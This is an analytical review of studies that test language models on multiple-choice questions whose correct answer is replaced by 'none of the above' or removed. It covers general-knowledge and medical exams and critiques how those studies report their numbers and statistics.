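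A Qwen model of the same size, which DeepSeek had trained on the output of its reasoning model R1, had the smallest drop. Elhady and colleagues attribute this to better reasoning. But they used letter-probability scoring in this experiment, so the model could not reason in writing before answering. It also had less accuracy to lose, since it scored only 60.8% on the original questions, and its 53.4% on the altered questions was still below Qwen2.5-7B's score on them.

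In a second experiment, the researchers asked 14 of the models for a chain of thought on the MMLU family of tests. The average drop was 5.2 points with reasoning, only slightly smaller than the 5.6 points with direct answers. They conclude that the altered tests are hard even for models that reason step by step.

That average hides two opposite effects, which show up when the results in their table are grouped by type of model:

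| Type of model | Drop with direct answers | Drop with chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Six base models, trained only to continue text | 6.7 | 8.2 |
| Six instruction-tuned models, trained to follow requests | 5.0 | 3.3 |
| Two models trained on R1's reasoning | 4.2 | 2.3 |

Writing out their reasoning reduced the drop for the models that people would normally ask to reason, though a small drop remained in every case. The drop for the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B shrank from 5.3 points to 1.7, but the base version's drop grew from 6.9 to 14.6. Among three commercial models that also wrote out their reasoning, GPT-4o lost 3.9 points, Gemini Flash 2.0 lost 7.8 and GPT-4o-mini lost 8.2.

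### Questions with a second-best answer

Replacing the correct answer with "none of the above" only works if all the other options are wrong. Elhady and colleagues give the example of a question that asks for the best definition of media convergence. The correct answer is the merging of different media into one digital format. Another option, the conglomeration of media companies into large corporations, is a worse but still plausible definition. Once the correct answer is removed, this option becomes the best one left, so choosing it is reasonable, but the altered test would mark it as an error.

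Elhady and colleagues call such questions *single-best-answer* items. They labeled a sample by hand, used GPT-4o-mini to label more, and trained a small classifier on the results. They report that the classifier flagged 20.3% of MMLU and 3% to 5% of the questions in the sets on common sense, truthfulness and school science. In a hand-labeled sample of MMLU, the figure was 17.3%. WiCkeD leaves the flagged items unchanged.

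Sánchez Salido and colleagues had no such safeguard. Their script looked for options that would clash with the new wording, so it would not have flagged the media question, which has none. If a fifth of their 13,346 items are of this kind, a careful reader could dispute the answer key for about 2,700 of them.

This could explain much of the drop for the best models. Suppose that o3-mini answered 89% of these items correctly in their original form, as it did on MMLU overall, and then always chose the second-best answer. Its score would fall by about 18 points, out of a total drop of 24. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the same calculation gives about 13 points out of 57. These are upper limits, because a model may choose NOTA on some of the disputed items, but poor reasoning may account for only a small part of o3-mini's drop.

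The share of unsuitable items may be higher than a fifth. In *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o use written rules to judge which MMLU questions could take a NOTA option. It accepted 73% of the items in science, technology and mathematics, but only 50% in the social sciences. One unsuitable question asks what an unborn vertebrate is called once it has the basic structure of its kind. If the correct answer, "a fetus", is removed, "an embryo", a nearby stage, becomes tempting. These judgments are rough, as people and GPT-4o agreed on only 72.4% of a sample of 200. In the medical experiment by Bedi and colleagues, a clinician rejected 32 of 100 items.

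### How much do models lose when the key is gone?

WiCkeD's average drop of 12 points looks mild next to the 36 points that Sánchez Salido and colleagues found on MMLU. But most of WiCkeD's items keep their correct answer, so the average dilutes the effect. The overall drop combines two parts:

overall drop = (share of items that lose the key × drop on those items) + (share that keep it × drop on those items).

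If every item has four options, the method alters every item, and models do as well as before when the correct answer remains, then the whole 12-point drop would come from the quarter of items where "none of the above" replaced the correct answer. Accuracy on those items would fall by 12 ÷ ¼ = 48 points.

The estimate depends on all three assumptions. If models also lose five points on the items that keep their correct answer, because they sometimes choose NOTA by mistake, the estimated loss on the remaining items falls to 33 points. Correcting the other two assumptions raises the estimate. WiCkeD doesn't alter single-best-answer items, so only about 20% of MMLU's questions lose their correct answer. In MMLU-Pro, one of the revised versions, only about 8% do, because its items have up to ten options. If the average across all the benchmarks were a fifth, a 12-point drop would mean a 60-point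 loss on the items that lose their correct answer.

For the MMLU family alone, the drop with direct answers was 5.6 points, and an average of about 17% of items lose their correct answer. Dividing the drop by that share gives a loss of 34 points on those items, close to what Sánchez Salido and colleagues measured when they replaced the correct answer on every item. For GPT-4o, the drop was 3.9 points, and the same division gives about 24, compared with 26 in their experiment. The match is partly luck, since the two studies used different prompts and mostly different models. Still, the small drops in one study and the large drops in the other could easily come from the same behavior.

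### Measuring NOTA as key and as distractor separately

Tam and colleagues avoided this guesswork by making two altered versions of the MMLU questions that had passed their check, one in which NOTA replaced the correct answer and another in which it replaced a distractor. They tested 28 models, all with a chain of thought.

Scores stayed close to the originals when "none of the above" was a distractor, but accuracy fell by 30% to 50% in most cases when it was the correct answer. DeepSeek-V3 went from 90.8% to 65.7%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro from 90.1% to 60.3%. Second-best answers are unlikely to explain the whole drop, because the researchers had removed many of the unsuitable questions.

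The pattern across subjects resembles o3-mini's. Accuracy fell by 18% in college mathematics and 66% in business ethics, although the paper's abstract gives the business ethics drop as 48%. Tam and colleagues suggest that in mathematics a model calculates the answer first and then looks for it among the options, while in ethics it has to weigh the options against each other. They conclude that models cannot systematically reject every option.

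Two of their other experiments suggest a simpler cause. In the first, they varied the wording of the NOTA option. GPT-4o-mini was right 38% of the time with "Answer not found" and 49% with a statement that none of the options was correct. For an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, accuracy ranged from 13% with "Answer not found" to 32% with "None of the above". The problems and wrong answers stayed the same, so these differences come more from the wording than from the ability to solve the problems.

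Second, they trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on examples that included NOTA, using correct and incorrect responses that a Llama model had written. The table shows its percent accuracy on MMLU before and after training.

| Version of the test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.2 | 63.6 |
| NOTA as key | 28.5 | 57.7 |
| NOTA as distractor | 64.1 | 54.7 |

When NOTA was correct, the model's accuracy doubled, rising by 29 points, although it had become no better at the original questions. Much of its apparent inability to reason was therefore a tendency to avoid NOTA that a little practice could overcome. Some of the gain came from choosing NOTA more often in general, which also lowered accuracy by nine points when NOTA was wrong. But the gain was about three times as large as that loss, so the model had also learned to recognize when NOTA was correct.

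### Newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated either of the two main 2025 experiments on MMLU with models from late 2025 or 2026, so it is unknown how much the scores of today's leading models would drop on those altered tests. A few studies of other kinds of questions give some indication.

The closest study is *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026). It used questions about long reading passages, removed the correct answer from two in every five, and gave every question a "none of these" option. It tested 11 models with their thinking mode off or at its lowest setting. The table gives the two kinds of error for five of the models.

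| Model | Chose another option when NOTA was correct | Chose NOTA when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 10% | 18% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 12% | 27% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 34% | 14% |
| Qwen3-32B | 52% | 11% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 56% | 15% |

Of the 11 models, even the one worst at recognizing a missing answer chose NOTA 44% of the time when it was correct, well above the 25% expected from guessing. None of them avoided NOTA as GPT-3.5 Turbo had. The two newest Gemini models more often make the opposite mistake, choosing NOTA when the right answer is in the list. That tendency would raise their scores in an experiment where NOTA was always correct. These results are only loosely comparable with those on MMLU, because here the passage contains the information a model needs to reject the wrong options.

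*DialToM* (2026), a test in which models predict how a conversation will continue, also measured both kinds of error. When NOTA was correct, the models' accuracy ranged from 53% to 99%. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose NOTA in 93% to 99% of those cases, depending on the type of conversation, and in no more than 4% of the cases where another option was correct. This is strong evidence that at least one recent model can use a NOTA option properly on this task.

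*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) reports less encouraging results. Each model was asked to rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "None of the above" became correct, and then to answer its own version. The chance-corrected scores were 0.71 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.31 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.13 for GPT-5.2. With a standard error of 0.16, GPT-5.2's score is indistinguishable from chance. But a model could also fail this test by mistakenly leaving a correct answer among the options when it rewrites the question. It would then be right to reject "None of the above", but the scoring would count that as a failure.

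## The same replacement in medical licensing questions

MedQA is a collection of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing examinations in the United States, mainland China and Taiwan. Recent language models score very high on it. In *Evaluating GPT-5 as a Multimodal Clinical Reasoner* (2026), GPT-5 answered 95.84% of the American questions correctly. Such scores have prompted calls to use the models in clinics. In August 2025, Bedi and colleagues at Stanford University tested whether such scores reflect reasoning by making "none of the above" the correct answer, as Sánchez Salido and colleagues had done with general knowledge questions. The press covered their short study, published in *JAMA Network Open*, and some of the coverage repeated mistakes in how the study reported its numbers.

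### Sixty-eight questions and a clinician's check

The researchers drew 100 questions from MedQA and replaced each correct answer with "None of the other answers". A clinician read every altered question to confirm that the new option was correct, and 68 questions passed. Dolan (2025), in *Top AI models fail spectacularly when faced with slightly altered medical questions*, describes one of them. A newborn has an inward-turning foot, a condition that usually resolves on its own, and the original answer is "Reassurance". With "Reassurance" replaced, a model has to reject all the remaining treatments and tests to answer correctly.

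The check was necessary because licensing questions often ask for the most appropriate next step, which can make them single-best-answer items. The clinician rejected nearly a third of the sample. But one person made all these judgments, so nobody knows how often a second clinician would have agreed. If six doubtful questions passed the check, they could account for the smallest drop in the study.

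Six models answered the 68 questions in both versions. The prompts contained no solved examples and asked for a chain of thought. This makes the study a fairer test of reasoning than the experiment by Sánchez Salido and colleagues, where most models had to answer with only a letter.

| Model | Original | NOTA as key | Drop in points | Net loss in questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.65% | 83.82% | 8.82 | 6 |
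| o3-mini | 95.59% | 79.41% | 16.18 | 11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o | 88.24% | 61.76% | 26.47 | 18 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash or Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 92.65% | 58.82% | 33.82 | 23 |
| GPT-4o or Gemini 2.0 Flash | 85.29% | 48.53% | 36.76 | 25 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.88% | 42.65% | 38.24 | 26 |

Three rows above have two names because the study's published table and its text give different results for the same models. The study numbers its models 1 to 6, with Claude as model 3, Gemini as model 4 and GPT-4o as model 5. These three lose 18, 23 and 25 questions respectively in the published table, but 23, 25 and 18 in the text. The first name in each of the three rows follows the published table, and the second follows the text.

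No correction seems to have appeared. The published table lists the models in order of increasing drop, so someone may have sorted the rows and then renumbered them, in which case the text is right. The results of Sánchez Salido and colleagues weakly support this, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost more than GPT-4o on both of their question sets. Later writers have used one version or the other. The Decoder's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning and are just matching patterns, study finds* gives GPT-4o a drop of 36.8 points, as does the 2026 evaluation of GPT-5, while Dolan puts it at "over 25 percent". The study is therefore not a reliable basis for ranking the three models, but in both versions the two reasoning models lost least and Llama lost most.

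### Wrong answers and net losses

The text of the study also reports the drops in correct answers as if they were the total numbers of wrong answers. It states that "6 of 68 questions were incorrect" for DeepSeek-R1, but six is the difference between the 63 questions that the model got right originally and the 57 that it got right after the change. DeepSeek-R1 got 11 of the altered questions wrong, and Llama got 39 wrong, not 26.

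Scimex's *AI may be good at parroting medical answers*, a summary for journalists, repeated the figures of six and 26 as wrong answers. It also incorrectly described the researchers as having replaced answers in data that the chatbots were searching, when they had replaced options in the questions. Dolan wrote that Llama answered "nearly 40 percent more questions incorrectly", but its wrong answers tripled, from 13 to 39. The study calls its percentage-point drops "relative", which makes this kind of mistake easy. The Decoder correctly reported drops in percentage points, but added that chain-of-thought prompts had not helped the models reach the right answer reliably. Every model received such a prompt for both versions, so the study cannot show how much the prompts helped.

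### Is the smallest drop more than chance?

Each model answered the same questions before and after the change, so the researchers could compare its answers question by question. They used McNemar's test, a standard method for paired results that are either right or wrong. The test ignores questions with the same result both times. It counts the *losses*, which were right before the change and wrong after it, and the *gains*, which were wrong before and right after. If the change made no difference, losses and gains would be equally likely. The p-value is the probability, under that assumption, of a split at least as uneven as the observed one. Researchers usually call a result significant if p is below 0.05.

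DeepSeek-R1 had a net loss of six. If that means six losses and no gains, it is like tossing a coin six times and getting the same side every time:

p = 2 × (½)⁶ = 0.031.

Seven losses and one gain produce the same drop in accuracy, but a different p-value. Of the 256 possible sequences of eight tosses, nine have at most one head and nine have at most one tail, so

p = 18 / 256 = 0.070.

DeepSeek-R1 got five of the original questions wrong, so it could have gained at most five after the replacement. Bedi and colleagues call its decline statistically significant, but they don't report the p-value or the separate numbers of losses and gains. A common approximate version of McNemar's test would give a p-value of about 0.03 even for seven losses and one gain. Whether the drop is significant could therefore depend on a single question, or on which version of the test the researchers ran.

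This problem does not affect the other five drops. For instance, o3-mini missed only three of the original questions, so it had at most three gains. Even 14 losses and three gains would give a p-value of about 0.01.

The confidence intervals should show how precise the drops are, but their limits don't fit a sample of 68 questions. Bedi and colleagues calculated the intervals by bootstrapping, in which a program draws 68 questions at random from the 68, allowing repeats, calculates the drop, and does this 1,000 times to see how much the result varies. Each drop is a whole number of questions divided by 68, so the limits should be multiples of 1/68. Instead, all the limits in the table are multiples of 1/74. For DeepSeek-R1, for example, the interval runs from 2.70 points (2/74) to 18.92 points (14/74).

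The researchers most likely calculated the intervals on an earlier set of 74 questions and didn't update them. The midpoint of every interval is also one to four points above the corresponding drop, as if the drops had been slightly larger in the earlier set. A note under the table confusingly attributes the intervals to McNemar's test. The practical effect is small. With six losses and no gains, bootstrapping on 68 questions would give DeepSeek-R1 an interval of about 3 to 16 points.

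The study also doesn't mention repeated runs of either version. This omission matters little for a drop of 26 questions but could matter a good deal for a drop of six.

### From exam questions to patients

Bedi and colleagues take the drops as a sign of pattern matching and a warning about clinical use. A system that falls from 80% to 42%, they write, "would be unreliable in clinical settings, where novel presentations are common". They recommend limiting clinical use to supporting roles under human oversight until models maintain their performance in novel scenarios.

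The study measured something narrower than this. The patients' symptoms, histories and test results stay word for word the same in the altered questions, so the patients aren't novel. Only one answer option changes. A model may diagnose the patient correctly, fail to find the diagnosis or treatment among the options, and choose the closest one. The grader would mark that wrong, but it's a different failure from not recognizing an unusual disease. The chains of thought might have shown how often this happened, but the study reports only accuracy.

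The models may also have avoided the NOTA option, as several did on MMLU. The study has no version of the questions in which NOTA is wrong, so it can't show how much of each drop came from avoiding that option.

The drop would still matter in some clinical uses. A doctor might give a model a short list of possible diagnoses that leaves out the right one, and a model that picks the best option listed could do harm. That is a good reason to want models that can reject every option, but the drop is much less direct evidence of how models handle unfamiliar patients.

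The study lists its small sample as a limitation, along with testing the models without solved examples, medical documents to consult or additional training. In an interview with Dolan, Bedi added that all the questions came from one exam, that other tests of reasoning might reveal different strengths, and that hospitals would probably use more sophisticated setups.

Bedi gave a stronger reason for caution in the same interview, saying that fewer than 5% of papers evaluate language models on real patient data, which can be messy and fragmented. In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026) list skills that a written exam leaves out, such as taking a patient's history, performing a physical examination and making decisions with incomplete information. These objections would apply equally to a model that lost no accuracy when NOTA became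 the correct answer.

### Newer models and other exams

Nobody seems to have published a letter disputing the study or run its 68 questions on newer models. The evaluation of GPT-5 proposes the NOTA test as future work and repeats the Stanford team's argument for it, but tested GPT-5 only on ordinary questions.

Lasik and colleagues ran the closest repetition, replacing the correct answer with "none of the answers is correct" in thousands of questions from Polish medical exams. They tested 21 models, mostly open ones, and left out the leading commercial models because of the cost. The table gives accuracy in percent on the final exam for medical graduates, which exists in Polish and English. Each question has five options, so random guessing would average 20%.

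| Model | English, original | English, NOTA as key | Polish, original | Polish, NOTA as key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 89.0 | 57.0 | 88.3 | 52.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.6 | 14.1 | 78.4 | 12.6 |
| MedGemma 27B | 76.4 | 14.5 | 75.7 | 10.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 74.6 | 15.7 | 74.5 | 9.9 |
| MediPhi | 63.5 | 20.1 | 33.5 | 61.0 |

Both studies tested Llama 3.3 70B. Its original scores were similar, 81% on MedQA and 83% on the Polish exam in English, but it lost 38 points on MedQA and 68 on the Polish exam. Much of the difference between these drops may come from the method. Lasik and colleagues had the models answer without writing out any reasoning, and they selected the questions with automatic text patterns instead of a clinician's judgment.

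The way they selected questions may also have made the task harder. If a question made sense without its options, they usually set it aside for an open-ended test, even if NOTA could have replaced its correct answer. This left the NOTA group with more questions that a model can answer only by comparing the options, and those are harder once the correct option is gone. For all these reasons, Qwen3.5-122B's 32-point drop is weak evidence of how the same model would do on checked questions with time to reason.

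Medical training made almost no difference in the only pair of models that allows a direct comparison. MedGemma 27B, a medical version of Gemma 3 27B, scored about the same as the general model on the altered questions in both languages.

MediPhi, a small medical model, shows how misleading this kind of test can be. It scored 33.5% on the original Polish questions, one of the lowest results, but 61.0% on the altered ones, higher than any other model, including Qwen3.5-122B. In English, the same change lowered its score from 63.5% to 20.1%. Lasik and colleagues attribute the Polish gain to a bias toward the NOTA option, which replaces the correct answer in every altered question and so always earns a point.

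They also looked for signs that the models had seen the exam questions in training. For Llama 3.3 70B, their method estimated contamination at 17.5% to 18% for the 2015 exams and 13.5% to 18% for the 2026 exams. Because Llama 3.3 came out before 2026, much of the estimated contamination must be false positives. The method checks only for exposure to the questions, not to their answers, but memorized exam questions are unlikely to explain a drop of more than 60 points.

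Other research mixes questions whose correct answer is missing with ordinary medical questions, to test whether models notice. Griot, Hemptinne and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models lack essential metacognition for reliable medical reasoning*, found significant gaps in how well models recognize the limits of their knowledge. *Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026) used their test, MetaMedQA, on two OpenAI models. GPT-5.5 noticed the missing answer in 67.8% of such cases, and the much smaller GPT-4.1 nano in 19.1%. GPT-5.5 scored 84.9% over all 1,373 questions, so missing answers remained a particular weakness. It was also very confident in its answers, including many of the wrong ones.

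GPT-5.5's score of 67.8% is lower than the 83.8% that DeepSeek-R1, a much older model, scored on the altered questions in the Stanford study. The two tests used different questions and prompts, which may have affected the scores more than the models' ability to reason about patients did.

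## Removing the correct answer and allowing the model to decline

When "none of the above" is the correct answer, a model's score depends partly on how readily the model picks that option. Some researchers therefore delete the correct answer without replacing it.

### Two wrong options and an order to choose

In *Wait, that's not an option*, Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues (2024) gave models questions with two options, both wrong. One item asks for 0 + 0 and offers 1 and 4. They used sums like this, 400 questions from MMLU and 200 from the medical test MedMCQA. They instructed the models to "Respond solely with A or B". One version of the prompt added a warning that the answer might not be among the options, one added nothing, and one required the model to choose exactly one option. A model earned a point only if it broke the A-or-B instruction, either by objecting that neither option was right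 or by writing the correct answer itself.

The models date from 2024, so the results are mainly of historical interest. The table shows how often some of them objected to the sums, in percent. The second column is a control in which one of the two options was correct. Unlike base models, "aligned" models have had further training on human preferences.

| Model | Accuracy with a correct option | Objected: warned | Objected: no hint | Objected: told to choose one |
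|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100 | 99 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100 | 97.3 | 64.5 | 57.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 94.5 | 100 | 42.5 | 91.5 |
| Qwen2-Math-7B, base | 100 | 100 | 99 | 95.5 |
| Qwen2-Math-7B, aligned | 89.1 | 53 | 16 | 16 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B, base | 100 | 99 | 92 | 94.5 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B, aligned | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

When warned that the correct answer might be missing, Claude 3.5 Sonnet objected to nearly all of the sums. It objected to none when told to choose an option, so its score reflected the instructions rather than its ability to do the arithmetic. In one comparison where the prompt gave no other hint, removing the instruction to answer only A or B raised the rate of objections from 9% to 84%.

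Góral and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful can weaken their judgment, since several base models objected more often than their aligned versions. But base models have not been trained to follow instructions, and one that ignores the rule about A and B and writes the answer to the sum gets full marks. The aligned DeepSeekMath also objected every time. Llama 3.1 405B objected more often when told to choose one option than when given no hint, which neither helpfulness nor obedience explains.

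Asking for step-by-step reasoning helped a great deal, but not always. Claude 3 Haiku worked out that 59 + 63 is 122 and then wrote "Therefore, the answer is B. 123". Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini also kept choosing an answer when the researchers replaced the numbers with unrelated nouns such as "chair" and "apple".

The researchers gave 50 people a quiz of 30 sums, three of which had no correct option. Participants typed their answers, so they could point out that no option was correct. Fourteen found none of the three trick questions. The paper's other figures are unreliable. It says that participants found an average of 2.02 trick questions, but if 14 people found none and 15 missed only one, as it also says, the average could be at most 1.86. The paper also says that "over 80%" struggled with the invalid options. That may refer to the 84% left after excluding the eight people with perfect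 scores on the whole quiz, but some of that 84% may have made mistakes only on ordinary sums.

### Counting only the questions a model can solve

Kim and Jung removed the conflict between instructions. In their October 2026 experiment, they told models in the prompt to answer ABSTAIN if none of the choices was correct. They also included a scoring rule of +4 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for ABSTAIN. No model could earn the +4, but the researchers kept it in the rule to avoid revealing that the correct answer had been removed.

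The researchers used the mathematics questions in MMLU-Pro, which have ten options, so removing the listed answer left nine. Sometimes one of the remaining options is also correct. For example, one question asks for the ratio of 15 toucans to 60 parrots, and the listed answer is 1:04, but 15:60 is also an option. With help from ChatGPT and Gemini, the researchers checked 1,237 questions and dropped 72 that had another possibly correct option and 47 with doubtful answer keys, which left 1,118.

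A model that picks a wrong option may not know the answer, so its choice doesn't show whether it can notice that the answer is missing. Kim and Jung therefore ran the original questions three times and counted only those that the model got right every time. With ten options, a random guesser would get a question right all three times only once in a thousand. This check is weaker for the GPT-4.1 models, which ran at a setting that makes their answers nearly repeatable, so a lucky guess could easily recur.

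| Model and questions | Original accuracy | Items solved in all three runs | Wrong option chosen on those items |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, mathematics | 98.3% | 1,080 of 1,118 | 10.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, mathematics | 96.7% | 1,051 of 1,118 | 19.4% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash, mathematics | 96.2% | 1,025 of 1,118 | 9.1% |
| GPT-5-mini, mathematics | 97.5% | 1,068 of 1,118 | 12.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 91.4% | 847 of 1,118 | 8.6% |
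| GPT-4.1 nano, mathematics | 78.1% | 726 of 1,118 | 45.5% |
| GPT-5-mini, mixed MMLU subjects | 94.0% | 309 of 340 | 42.2% |

Each model has its own set of solved items, so Kim and Jung advise against comparing the last column across models. For GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5, though, each set covers at least 94% of the questions, and the gap between the two models is about the same over all 1,118 questions (11.6% against 20.7%). But the models ran at different effort settings, low for GPT-5 and medium for Claude, and more thinking might improve both.

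Qwen3-8B has the lowest error rate in the table, but after the correct answer was removed, the share of its responses that didn't finish within the token limit rose from 6% to 21%. Perhaps it kept searching for the missing answer. The error rates exclude unfinished responses, so they don't show what the model would have chosen in those cases.

Some of the remaining errors may come from flawed questions. Filtering had already lowered GPT-5's error rate from 13.5% to 10.2%, and GPT-5, Gemini 3.0 Flash and Qwen3-8B all ended up close to 9% or 10%. If they failed on the same items, those items would be worth rechecking. Flawed questions can't easily explain why Claude Sonnet 5 chose a wrong option twice as often as Gemini.

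Defensible second-best answers could explain more of the result on mixed subjects. Kim and Jung took the mixed-subject questions from Góral and colleagues' MMLU set and kept 340 of the 400, or 85%. When Tam and colleagues had GPT-4o judge which MMLU questions could take a "none of the above" option, it accepted 73% in scientific and technical subjects but only 50% in the social sciences. Many of the 340 may therefore still have a defensible second-best answer, and a model that chose it would be counted as failing.

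How often models choose "none of the above" (NOTA) also depends on the wrong options. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) removed every correct choice from lists of options and offered NOTA. When the remaining choices were drawn at random from elsewhere in the dataset, models picked NOTA 93% to 100% of the time. With the original distractors, they picked it 79% to 88% of the time on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions, and 7% to 37% of the time on ECtHR, a set of human rights cases.

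### The convention that one option is right

Kim and Jung print two pairs of responses from GPT-5-mini that show how it can solve a problem and still choose a wrong option. In one pair, the model calculates the sum of an infinite series as 1.58198 and chooses 1.581 in the original version. When that option is removed, it repeats the calculation, notes that 1.618 is the closest choice and picks it. The original key was also an approximation, and not correctly rounded to three places, so the model had earned the point the first time by choosing the nearest number.

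The other question is how many points a network needs to guarantee either three points that are all connected to one another or two that are not connected. The answer is 3. When 3 is missing from the options, the model identifies the omission, but then brings up a related, better-known problem whose answer is 6 and concludes that 6, which is listed, "must be" the intended answer. In effect, it treats the question as if it contained a misprint. A student might do the same in an exam, where every question is supposed to have an answer, but the prompt had told the model to abstain in this case.

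*LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* had proposed that models treat their choice as the most accurate option available, but not as the only correct one. The two examples fit that description. They also suggest that the model did the mathematics correctly and made its error afterward, when it had to turn its result into one of the listed choices.

Kim and Jung measured how much the wording of the instruction matters by comparing three versions, all of which gave the same scoring rule and allowed ABSTAIN. The numbers below are the percentages of solved items on which the model chose a wrong option.

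| Model | Told to maximize its expected score | Told to abstain if unsure | Told to abstain if no choice is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 31.2 | 32.5 | 9.1 |
| GPT-5-mini | 23.5 | 21.5 | 12.8 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 41.1 | 48.2 | 27.6 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 75.7 | 65.0 | 45.5 |

Telling models that there might be no correct choice removed 71% of Gemini's wrong choices and between 33% and 46% of those made by the other five models in this comparison. The errors it removed probably came from the usual assumption that one option is right. They can't have come from an inability to solve the questions, which were the same with and without the warning. Telling models to abstain if unsure helped much less, and it made GPT-4.1 mini worse. That makes sense, since a model that has just calculated 1.58198 has no grounds for treating its answer as uncertain.

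It is less clear how much of the rest comes from models following the convention. The misprint example shows that models can follow it even after an explicit instruction, so the convention could account for more than these percentages. But the instruction may also have made models more willing to abstain in general, without making them better at noticing a missing answer. Kim and Jung can't separate the two effects because they didn't offer ABSTAIN on questions that still contained the correct answer.

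Small changes in wording can make models abstain much more often. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) asked small open models ordinary factual questions without answer options. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%.

Written reasoning also affects how often a model chooses a wrong option. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so on 69.5% of the mathematics items it had solved when it answered without a chain of thought, and on 13.6% when it used one. For GPT-5-mini, which reasons before answering in either case, the rates were 13.4% and 12.8%.

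### When guessing pays

A model that finds its answer missing might suspect that it has made a mistake and that one of the listed options is right after all. Whether it should then choose depends on the penalty. If an option has probability p of being right and a wrong choice costs x points, the expected score for choosing it is

4p − x(1 − p).

ABSTAIN scores 0, so choosing pays when 4p is greater than x(1 − p), which rearranges to

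p > x / (4 + x).

For penalties of 0.5, 1 and 2 points, the thresholds are 11%, 20% and 33%. Suppose a model calculates that Mia has 57 pencils left, but 57 is not among the options. It estimates a 25% chance that it made an error and the answer is 67. With a one-point penalty, choosing 67 has an expected score of 4 × 0.25 − 1 × 0.75 = 0.25, so the model should choose it. With a two-point penalty, the expected score is −0.5, so it should abstain.

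A model that followed this rule would choose less often as the penalty rose, provided that some of its estimates fell between 11% and 33%. Kim and Jung found almost no change:

| Model | Penalty 0.5 | Penalty 1 | Penalty 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 10.2% | 9.1% | 9.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 13.5% | 13.6% | 12.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 13.1% | 12.8% | 13.2% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 46.8% | 45.5% | 46.4% |

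The models may have ignored the penalty, but the flat results don't prove it. A model that is certain 6 is the intended answer should choose it at any of these penalties, and one that is certain no option is right should always abstain. Kim and Jung didn't ask the models for probabilities, so we can't tell how many estimates fell in the range where the penalty matters. They also varied the penalty only in prompts that told models to abstain if no choice was correct, and that instruction determines what to do whatever the penalty.

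The number of remaining options also affects whether guessing pays off. If one of them were right, a blind guess on the mathematics questions would have a one in nine chance, which breaks even at a penalty of 0.5 and loses points on average at the higher penalties. On the mixed MMLU questions only three options remain, so a blind guess would have a 33% chance and gain two-thirds of a point on average at a penalty of 1. Guessing on those questions would therefore be a good strategy under the convention that one option is right. This might account for some of GPT-5-mini's 42.2%, although the instruction stated that the convention might not hold.

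In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried a much wider range of penalties on ordinary questions and also asked models how confident they were. A correct answer earned one point and a wrong one lost between 0.1 and 100, so the confidence needed to justify answering ran from 9% to 99%. On the same scale, Kim and Jung's penalties run only from 0.125 to 0.5. Models' abstention rates still hardly changed with the penalty. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test, GPT-5-mini's stated confidence averaged 67% at penalties of 10 or more, where answering is worthwhile only with at least 91% confidence. Its decisions to answer or abstain matched its stated confidence just 26% of the time. Abstaining whenever that confidence was too low would have cut its average loss by more than four-fifths.

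Moon found the same insensitivity in small models. When the prompt named "I abstain" as a possible reply, raising the stated threshold for answering from 50% to 90% changed how often they abstained by less than one percentage point. But Moon also reviews experiments in which larger models abstained more as the threshold rose, though less often than the rule required.

### Reversing the conditions instead of deleting the answer

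Changing the facts in a question can also leave it without a correct option. *DiagnosticIQ* (De Silva, Patel and colleagues, 2026) contains 6,690 questions built from 118 rules that engineers use to diagnose faults in equipment such as chillers and air handling units. A rule might link a set of sensor readings to a worn belt or a faulty valve. In one variant of the test, the researchers reversed every comparison, so that "above 5 kilowatts" became "below 5 kilowatts", and added a "none of the above" (NOTA) option. They argue that the original answer no longer has support and that NOTA is the only valid choice.

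Claude Opus 4.6 kept the old answer in 63% of cases, chose "none of the above" in 21% and switched to another option in 16%. None of the eight models tested chose "none of the above" more than 24% of the time. De Silva and colleagues conclude that models treat the rules "more as templates to recognize than as conditions to evaluate".

The standard prompt does not include a rule that links readings to faults. The model therefore can't check whether a rule still applies and has to judge from general engineering knowledge which fault fits best. It is given a description of the equipment, the readings and how long they lasted, followed by a request for something like the "MOST likely cause among the options", which encourages it to choose one.

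A reversed comparison doesn't always rule out the old cause either. In one of the original questions, a chiller is switched off but has drawn more than 5 kilowatts for three hours, and the correct answer is that an oil heater could be running. In the reversed version, the chiller draws less than 5 kilowatts, which an oil heater could also explain. The heater is still more plausible than the other options, such as clogged filters and excessive cooling. The researchers say they checked the altered questions by hand, but they don't report how people answered them. On 40 of the original questions, nine engineering practitioners averaged only 45%.

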